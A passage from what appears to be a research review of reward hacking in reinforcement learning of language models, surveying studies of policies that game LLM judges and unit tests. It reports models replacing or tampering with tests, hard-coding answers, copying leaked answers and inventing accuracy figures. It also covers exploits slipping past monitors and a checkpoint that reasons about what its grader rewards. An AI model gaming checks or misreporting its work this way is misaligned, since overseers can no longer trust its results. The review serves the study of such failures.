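This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only six runs, and the odds ratios are unstable. For the format bias on VerInstruct, the ratio was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. Propensity could also explain some of the differences. Every response with the rewarded feature was eligible for the same bonus, so a policy that rarely produced the feature would rarely have earned the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest this for the two runs without exploitation, which rewarded warm closings in instruction-following tasks and a rigid format in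 medical answers. Both features were uncommon in those tasks.

Raising the bonus for particular words on HealthBench from 0.3 to 1 also made exploitation begin earlier, at step 70 instead of step 133. GRPO removes the overall scale of the rewards, but a larger bonus is still larger relative to the differences in rubric score within a group.

A feature can also spread slowly after the policy discovers it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the rigid format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus. In the other five runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. When explicitly asked to use the rigid format, Qwen3-4B managed it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

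### What the policy lost

Training with the self-praise bonus left Qwen3-4B with a lower HealthBench score than it had before training, even though the error in its reward could never exceed 0.5. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the rubric alone, and 36.1 after training with the bonus.

The other biases did less harm. The policy scored 44.4 on HealthBench with a bonus for particular words and 43.2 with a bonus for a warm tone, so it improved a little but lost most of the benefit of clean training. A closing phrase may do less harm because it takes up little space and doesn't change the medical advice.

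Evaluating with another LLM judge might not have revealed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of responses, the policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the policy trained with the bonus scored 23.7 and the one trained without it scored 33.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores to responses with some of the habits that the exploiting policies learned.

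The exploitation was also hard to see in individual responses. Monitors that read samples one at a time, from 16 points in training, missed it in all three HealthBench runs where it occurred. An agent that could compare responses from different stages detected it in all six affected runs. The agent usually dated its start to within about 16 steps, but placed the start of the rigid format 82 steps too late.

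CHERRL shows how a policy responds to a large, consistent bias, but a real judge's biases may be smaller and may vary by question. The "clean" rubric score also comes from an LLM judge. Two of the researchers graded responses from 24 evaluation steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

### Exploits in ordinary training

Policies have learned self-praise in real rubric training without any planted bonus. Wang and colleagues cite several projects that ran into self-praise, flattery or padding, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* and *Writing-Zero*, both from 2025. These reports don't show how large a judge's natural preference for self-praise must be before a policy will learn it.

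*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) gives more detail about formatting, from an accidental case. Its 16 GRPO runs combined four base models with four reward mixtures. In 12 of them, GPT-4o supplied some or all of the reward by comparing answers to HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with references. The one run that went wrong trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA. The model behaved normally for about 400 steps, then its apparent accuracy jumped from about 30% to 95% within a few hundred steps. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had never trained on, its apparent accuracy rose from about 5% to 95%.

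The policy hadn't learned the answers. In a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the policy's responses correct, but only 6.7% of all the responses contained the reference answer. Repeating the grading five times gave almost the same result, so random variation in the verdicts didn't cause the gap between these percentages. The post doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

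On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's responses used headings and 55% had an invented section called "Key context", compared with at most 22% and 13% in the other runs. Su attributes the false verdicts to formatting. To test this, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure responses from several models without changing their answers, and the untrained model's apparent accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%.

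This is good evidence that presentation influenced the judge, but presentation probably isn't the whole explanation. Invented context is part of an answer's content, and it may have made a wrong answer more convincing. GPT-4o might also have corrected some answers while restructuring them, and the post doesn't report how many contained the reference answer afterwards. Restructuring also raised the exploiting policy's own SimpleQA score by ten points, which doesn't fit Su's claim that its style was already close to the best for this judge.

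Here the policy could find the exploit without anyone planting it, because chat models already use headings and bullet points in their answers. Training only had to make them more common. But the policy exploited this judge in only one of 12 runs, and other runs from the same base model didn't show the problem, so exploitation isn't guaranteed even when the model already produces the behavior it requires. Su's team later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and saw no further cases. But they use the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a more gradual exploit might look like real progress.

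### Policies that reason about the grader

So far, we have assumed that a policy finds an exploit by chance and repeats it because it earned a reward. A capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as forming a picture of the grader and acting on what the grader appears to reward. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give an example from a late training checkpoint of an OpenAI model. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

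Reward-seeking differs from exploiting a reward. A policy can learn a habit of skipping difficult tests without knowing that a grader exists, and a reward-seeking policy can behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues altered what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

The experiment used two copies of the same model, each fine-tuned on a different set of invented documents, such as papers and news articles. In the first set, graders rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while another authority preferred ordinary loops. The second set reversed the two preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference between how often the two copies use a given style. If the first copy wrote comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would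 be 50 points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another authority helps rule out the possibility that the documents merely made one style more familiar.

The team applied this test to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gap stayed small when the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership.

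The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but then needed that tool to finish the task. The late checkpoint's choice to keep or break its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or task completion. The early checkpoint's choice depended on this much less.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards. The grader gap of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 33 to 86 points after that training. The gap for Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which fits Redwood's view that this model hadn't learned to exploit rewards as strongly.

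These results make exposure a less reliable forecast, though a policy still has to produce an exploit and the judge still has to accept it. Propensity is stable only if the policy's behavior changes slowly. A reward-seeking policy might write no flattering summaries in 4,000 test samples, then write them routinely once it sees part of the rubric or infers from its rewards that the judge scores them highly. An estimate of its propensity made before training would be close to zero and would greatly understate how often it later writes them.

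Reward-seeking could also link exploits that are separate under the exposure account. If a policy learns to produce whatever the grader seems to reward, a reward for one exploit could make it more likely to try others that it has never produced. This is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues tested coding style and honesty, not exploits of a judge. Lyu and colleagues' small policy gives little evidence either way, because its exploits were memorised fixed strings.

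Developers would need to remeasure a reward-seeking policy's propensity for exploits at later checkpoints, and with prompts that reveal something about the grader. Even then, sampling can reveal only the exploits the policy already tries.

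## How does a policy game a rubric without any trick?

A policy can earn undeserved rubric credit with answers that look normal. It writes longer answers that touch on more of the criteria, and the judge gives full credit for points the answers only partly make. Wang and colleagues knew to look for self-praise because they had planted a bonus for it. Without an odd phrase or format to look for, researchers have to compare the training judge's verdicts with more reliable ones, then check whether the rubric itself measures the right thing.

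### One policy, two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted list of criteria (about 26 per medical question). In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The runs were otherwise identical, with 16 responses per prompt and a KL penalty of 0.01. On the base policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the majority of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both domains but costs much more to run.

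The three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) took no part in training. They regraded the policy's answers using the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge, so any difference in scores comes from the judges.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy's score on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, similarly rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and then fell to 27.7. (The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, but its figures give about a fifth.) With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 and stayed close to that. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy, but continuing it undid some of the benefit.

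### How much of the new credit is undeserved?

To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training judge accepts it at one checkpoint after rejecting it at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

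If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%. Requiring unanimous rejection makes the measure conservative.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In science, most of what the weak judge newly rewarded was wrong from the start. Larger policies didn't help. Those with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against the weak judge on medical questions, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

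The exploitation rate is a share, so it can rise even if the policy isn't earning more undeserved credit. This happens when real improvement slows and the judge's ordinary mistakes make up more of the remaining credit. In these runs, though, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had stalled, so undeserved credit was growing too.

### Three ways to pass a criterion without meeting it

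Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three types. One of their medical criteria shows how the types differ. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers described here are invented.

- **Partial compound** (36.0% of cases): the judge accepts an answer that meets only part of the criterion. The answer might state that plasma increases more than red cells but never mention dilution.
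- **Implicit as explicit** (34.6%): the judge fills in something the answer left out. The answer might say that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge infers that the writer had dilution in mind.
- **Imprecise verification** (29.4%): the judge accepts something related in place of the specific claim. The answer might say only that pregnancy changes the blood.

The weak judge gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed between domains or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect a basic difficulty in checking rubrics rather than a particular model's weaknesses.

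That may be right, but the categories are broad enough to cover most ways a grader can wrongly mark a criterion as met. Also, GPT-5.4 described each failure in one sentence, under instructions to leave out the subject matter, and a smaller model assigned that sentence to a category. The policy could therefore change what it wrote without changing the mix of categories.

Because of these mistakes, the policy also doesn't have to discover an exploit first. It has to produce a lone brace by chance before training can reinforce it, but ordinary answers already mention topics vaguely and make only half of a two-part point. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, the propensity is high from the first step.

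### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

A perfect judge would remove this undeserved credit, but the policy could still get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the panel compare the base model with the medical policy trained against the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without it.

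The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric.

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. In medicine, overall quality fell about twice as far with the weak judge as with the strong one, and in science about five times as far. But even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained policy beat its base model only 37.6% of the time.

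A plausible reason is that criteria rewarding an answer for containing something carry 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those penalising errors or unwanted material carry only 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. The share rose most for criteria that ask for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can satisfy many of those by adding a stock sentence.

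The answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims. For a given question, answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to have more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was no higher. The policy seems to have made more errors mostly because it made more claims.

This affects how to read the table, because the instructions for judging without a rubric defined factual correctness by the number of errors and told the panel to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. An answer that doubled in length with the same error rate would contain twice as many errors and lose points. That is a reasonable way to judge medical advice, but it means that part of the result comes from the instructions.

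Other groups have since found the same reversal. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same base model on the same medical data with a newer judge. They describe the rubric score as *recall*, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. The score does not measure *precision*, the share of the answer's sentences that are necessary and correct. Training raised recall from 22.6% to 35.7% but reduced precision from 46.6% to 25.5%, and answers became nearly four times longer. The trained policy beat the base model in only 3.1% of comparisons. These comparisons used the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, so they have the same bias against long answers.

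*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides a more independent check, using physician-written criteria that played no part in training. One example is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. After Qwen3-4B trained on medical rubrics, its rubric score on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its "appropriateness" score, based on the physicians' criteria, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These are averages over three training runs, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

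The damage doesn't occur in every domain. The same researchers also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing, and scored the policies in all four domains on one set of criteria for appropriateness. The score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. They don't know why writing improved.

### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the gaming to what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it more to scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points, because a policy can then miss the one decision that matters and make up the score with easier points elsewhere.

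To find out what raised the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's medical answers and measured the change on a 100-point scale. Naming a specific checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding correct material that no criterion required raised it by 22.7. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed its reward by about one point, so the reward barely reflected the loss of that advice.

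They then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the scores were combined. When a group of related criteria earned credit only if the answer met all of them, appropriateness after training was 34.9 instead of 26.0. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single score, appropriateness was 36.7. Halving the limit on response length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the damage.

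Changing the sum recovered only about a third of the loss. The researchers saw a similar effect when they kept the ordinary sum and added a missing criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness to 34.2. The sum and the missing criterion therefore each seem to explain part of the loss.

A new criterion probably needs a lot of weight to make a difference. The one in that experiment had between a fifth and a half of the weight of the entire original checklist. Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria, for necessity and correctness, and the trained policy's win rate against the base model rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random part of the checklist at each training step, to make the checklist harder to memorize.

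### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge. It measures how far the policy's ordinary answers differ from those it would write if it could see the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. The same policy then calculates how probable those answers are with the rubric and without it:

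gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without seeing the rubric.

This works because a policy that can see the rubric already writes answers that satisfy it. On medical questions, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when the rubric was in its prompt, about twice the highest score that the policy trained against the weak judge reached without the rubric. These answers give a fairly stable target, and the policy stops getting closer to it if it learns habits that only fool the judge.

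In all four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak reward. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

The gap can't be used to detect a flaw in the rubric, because its target is an answer written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until near the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would have seen steady progress, even though the panel preferred the base model when it judged without the rubric.

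### Can a panel of judges check a judge?

The reference panel is also made of LLM judges, so it may share the training judge's mistakes or make its own. To check, Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass/fail labels in each domain. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail" so that the more common label doesn't dominate. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and their unanimous verdict scored about 80. They describe this as similar to the agreement between human experts on comparable tasks.

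However, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so the strong training judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. We therefore can't assume that the panel is right when it disagrees with that judge, and some of the 15–28% of new credit that it rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, since it scored 76.3 and 74.5 and its exploitation rate rose during training. The experts had also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from a policy trained against a judge. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still fail on optimised ones.

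How large the damage appears can depend heavily on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores on the physicians' criteria fell by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, but by only 8.2 points when a judge from the same family as the training judge graded the same answers. DeepSeek agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure), but it did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

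*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids the problem by using a task where a program can calculate the exact reward for every output. Training on an overly generous verifier's score produced a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every replication, and the difference was statistically significant in most. This shows that such damage can occur even when it is measured without a reference judge, though it doesn't validate the panel's figures for medical answers.

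### Many small credits

With a master key, a policy gets the whole reward from one mistake by the judge. If a rubric has 26 equally weighted criteria, one mistake adds only 1/26 of the reward, or about 0.04, so the policy needs eight mistakes on the same answer to gain 0.3.

Suppose an answer meets ten of the 26 criteria and the judge accepts each of the other 16 with probability 0.2, independently. The average undeserved reward is 0.12, and there is less than a 1% chance that the judge wrongly accepts eight or more. If the policy learns to write vaguer, broader answers that raise that probability to 0.4, the average doubles to 0.25. Nearly every answer is then somewhat overrated, but no single reward looks suspicious, so a filter for outliers would find nothing.

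Real mistakes are probably not independent, because the judges in these experiments graded all of an answer's criteria in one pass, and a broad answer can seem to satisfy many of them at once. Correlated mistakes make large errors more common than in the example, but the undeserved credit still can't exceed the total weight of the criteria that the answer fails, which here is 16/26, or 0.62.

Small credits can still steer training, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards and answers that cover more topics consistently score slightly higher across questions.

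Gaps in the rubric add another kind of error. Even when the judge scores every criterion correctly, the answer can get worse in ways that no criterion measures. The proxy error then grows because the true value falls.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a KL penalty prevented most of the loss in appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the gain in rubric score too. The main runs, which had no penalty, reached a rubric score of 32.1, up from the untrained model's 26.6, but their appropriateness was 26.0. With a penalty of 0.01, the strength that Mahmoud and colleagues used, appropriateness was only 27.9 and the rubric score was 27.7. With a penalty of 0.04, appropriateness was 49.3, but the rubric score was only 28.4.

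## How do agents exploit unit tests, and how often?

A confident summary can't make a unit test pass, but an agent can still pass without solving the task if the test checks too little or the agent can change it. In the studies below, the rate of such exploits ranged from zero for some models to more than 90% of attempts for others after certain kinds of training.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures

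A test checks a limited number of cases, so code can pass by handling only those. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a grid-colouring problem for which the model's code returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. This *hard-coding* passes any test that checks only those three sizes.

An agent may also be able to change the test if it shares a workspace with it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small environment where the model has to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the problem file and the test file, so it can replace the test with one that always passes or change the target to a number it has already reached. A separate program checks the expression against the original problem, so the researchers know exactly which passes are false.

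Programs also reject correct work. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a check that compares answers as text. If the reference answer is (6 − e²)/(6e²), the check rejects the equal answer 1/e² − 1/6. This kind of mistake withholds reward from honest work without rewarding exploits. But if a test rejects every correct solution to a problem, only an exploit can earn a reward on it.

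### How often agents with tools take shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The agents had a command line and Python but no internet access. Their tasks were cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing damaged records. The prompt asked them only to complete the task and didn't mention cheating or monitoring.

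Thaman sorted the exploits into six types:

- **Leakage:** the agent takes the answer from a file that isn't part of the task. One o3 agent, which should have searched a 50 MB log, found a file of precomputed answers and copied them.
- **Tampering:** it changes the test, the scoring script or the settings.
- **Sequence manipulation:** it skips required steps and fakes their results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a model, but invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. The submission checker looked only for the file and the figures.
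- **Parser exploits:** it satisfies a shallow check of the output's format without supplying the content.
- **Special-casing:** it writes code that works only for the visible cases.
- **Denial of evaluation:** it tries to crash or stall the grader.

Sequence manipulation made up 31% of the exploits and leakage 24%. Models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually by saying the shortcut was more efficient.

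The table shows the share of runs with at least one exploit for seven of the models. The hard variants had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but offered the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
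| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

These rates measure how often agents attempted exploits, whether or not the exploits raised their scores. The final grader ran outside the agent's workspace and recomputed the results on hidden data. A run could also contain an exploit but produce the correct answer, as the o3 agent's run did.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The gap between their exploit rates suggests that reinforcement learning makes exploits more common. The rest of their training also differed, so Thaman treats this as an association.

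Every model had a higher exploit rate on the hard variants, where a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Thaman also linked tasks into chains in which each step needed the previous step's output. The exploit rate rose sharply when chains reached five steps. The fifth step was the first that agents couldn't check themselves, because the grader used data they couldn't see.

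Simple changes to the environment (restricting access to files, protecting the scoring code and verifying each step) reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in the share of tasks completed. The paper doesn't explain why the 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 rates on standard tasks.

The smallest rates deserve some caution. Thaman reports rates as low as 0.3% within a task family, but describes only ten instances per family with six steps each, and one exploit in those 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7%. The detection rules could also have missed some exploits. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% among such runs.

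### Newer models

Thaman's models date from 2025 or earlier. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several higher figures for newer models. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted an exploit in about 80% of its runs on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

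These figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that exploitation has become ten times as common. MirrorCode and SWE-bench Pro offered different opportunities for exploitation than Thaman's tasks did. The Cursor figure is a share of successes rather than of all attempts, and it depends on another language model's judgment. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models exploit tests more often. Cursor's report found that they generally do, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which gives models tests that no honest solution can pass, found the same trend, except among Claude models. SpecBench found the opposite trend.

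Telling an agent not to cheat may do little to stop it. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model exploited the task in 80% of attempts, both with the original prompt and when "Please do not cheat" was added. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

### A few bad examples before training

The benchmark rates describe finished models. To study how the behaviour develops, Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models with GRPO in their two-file environment. Models earned a reward for passing the test and a small additional reward for correct formatting. Only two learned to exploit the test, and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

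The researchers then took models that hadn't learned to exploit the test and fine-tuned them on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to clean such data. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and those solutions passed too. About 190 of the 15,599 examples (1.2%) were exploits.

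After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B exploited the test in 80–90% of attempts at their peak during training, and in over 96% in the final evaluation. The rate stayed close to zero for Llama 3.1 8B and below 20% for two smaller models.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the 190 exploits from that of the other 15,400 examples. Khalifa and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Exploitation began later with 5% than with the higher shares. For Qwen2.5-3B, it also levelled off at about 19% of attempts with the 5% share, compared with roughly half with the higher shares. A version of Qwen2.5-3B trained with reinforcement learning alone had reached about 60%, so a set of mostly honest examples may have reduced its cheating.

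The examples also influenced which exploit the policy learned. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always replaced the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without those examples, always changed the target instead. Both exploits pass almost every time, so their false-positive rates can't explain the difference. That leaves the other component of exposure, the policy's propensity to try each exploit, which fine-tuning had probably changed.

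### When exploits take over

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs to study when exploits become dominant. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems. In one environment, the policy could write its own test function, which the grader would run. In the other, the grader also accepted code that passed only the examples in the problem statement. An exploit and an honest solution earned the same reward, 3 points for passing plus 0.5 for code that compiled.

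The *onset* of exploitation was the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were exploits. To estimate how common exploits were before training, the researchers used up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Policies that started with more exploits didn't always reach onset sooner. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied by chance between runs with the same settings.

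These results qualify the account of exposure from Lyu and colleagues' experiments with judges, whose main runs all used the same training settings. Exposure may predict which exploit a policy will adopt first, but to predict when it will do so, we need to know how the policy is trained. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly argues that reward hacking depends on how training unfolds as well as how well developers specify the reward.

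Exploitation began earlier when the policy had more attempts per problem, probably because it had more chances to find a rare exploit. It also began earlier when training started with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves most hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit. Lyu and colleagues also found that hard problems made exploits more likely when a judge supplied the reward.

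As with judges, GRPO gives a lone exploit its largest advantage when every honest attempt in the group fails. When some honest attempts pass, the exploit's advantage is smaller, and the honest passes receive the same advantage. For example, if eight of 16 attempts pass honestly and one passes by an exploit, training reinforces the eight honest solutions along with the exploit.

Deng and colleagues also used their data to build a simulator. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, an exploit and anything else, and estimates how a reward on one problem changes behaviour on the others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median onset for eight training set-ups of the larger one with an average error of 11.3%. They also used it to choose four problem orderings, which delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings.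 Exploitation still took over in at least some runs with the chosen orderings, so a better ordering mainly gives developers more time to stop training.

The simulator also estimates which problems help an exploit spread. In the environment that accepted code that passed only the examples, faulty algorithms that happened to pass were fairly common at first. Hard-coded answers started out much rarer but became dominant. A likely reason is that a policy can hard-code answers to any problem that shows its test cases, while a faulty algorithm passes by luck on one problem.

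An exploit doesn't always spread this way. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced less cheating than the team expected. The team suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry an exploit from one problem to another, though the runs from Deng and colleagues show that they can in some environments. Having 26 exploit types may make carrying one over harder, since a trick that works on one problem may fail on the next.

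### Why random errors do less harm

Plesner and colleagues argue that training can work well even when tests are often wrong. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests. With probability p, they reversed every test result for all the attempts in a group. They then evaluated the trained model on 90 other problems, using correct tests.

The untrained model scored 0.487, and training with correct tests raised this to 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of that. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% or more it fell substantially. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

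GRPO can tolerate this kind of error because reversing all the results in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If A is the correct advantage, the average advantage over many groups is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 0.2, the average is 0.6 × A, so the updates are weaker but still point in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues note that this result ignores format penalties and GRPO's limits on each update. Errors that affected attempts separately did more harm. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.854 when 10% of individual test results were wrong, compared with 0.891 when 10% of whole groups were reversed.

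Plesner and colleagues redrew these random errors each time the policy returned to a problem, so the policy couldn't learn which wrong solutions would pass. Most exploitable flaws in real tests are persistent. A test that omits a case omits it every time, so the policy can learn to ignore that case. Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments don't cover such blind spots.

A grader's average error rate can be misleading when training can steer the policy toward the grader's errors. Suppose grader A reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. It accepts a correct solution 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so writing correct solutions is still the best strategy. Grader B makes no mistakes except that it always accepts one kind of worthless solution, which the policy writes once in a thousand attempts before training. B's error rate is then 0.1%, 200 times lower than A's.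 But if the policy's honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, they earn 0.4 on average under B, while the worthless solution earns 1. Once training has made the policy always write the worthless solution, B's error rate is 100%.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the judge's scores rose. This is consistent with the policy exploiting a persistent weakness in the judge, but there was only one run per judge, and the researchers didn't identify the weakness.

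### Can an exploit outscore honest success?

On a pass/fail test, an exploit can earn no more than the reward of 1 that a correct solution gets, so it becomes dominant by passing more reliably than honest work. If a policy solves 30% of its problems honestly but can pass all of them by replacing the test, the exploit earns more than three times as much reward on average. It adds no reward on problems the policy already solves every time.

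This limit applies only if the program returns pass or fail. A program that rewards faster code, for example, can score a faked measurement higher than any real improvement. In one of Thaman's speed-optimisation tasks, an agent reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed-up without making the code much faster.

To compare such tests with judges, we need to know how often the policy produces an exploit before training, how much undeserved reward the exploit earns, and how both depend on task difficulty. We also need the *score margin*, or how far the exploit outscores the best honest output the policy can produce. For a pass/fail test, the score margin is 0 on problems the policy can solve honestly and 1 on problems it can't.

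## Do judge scores fit the heavy-tailed picture better than unit tests?

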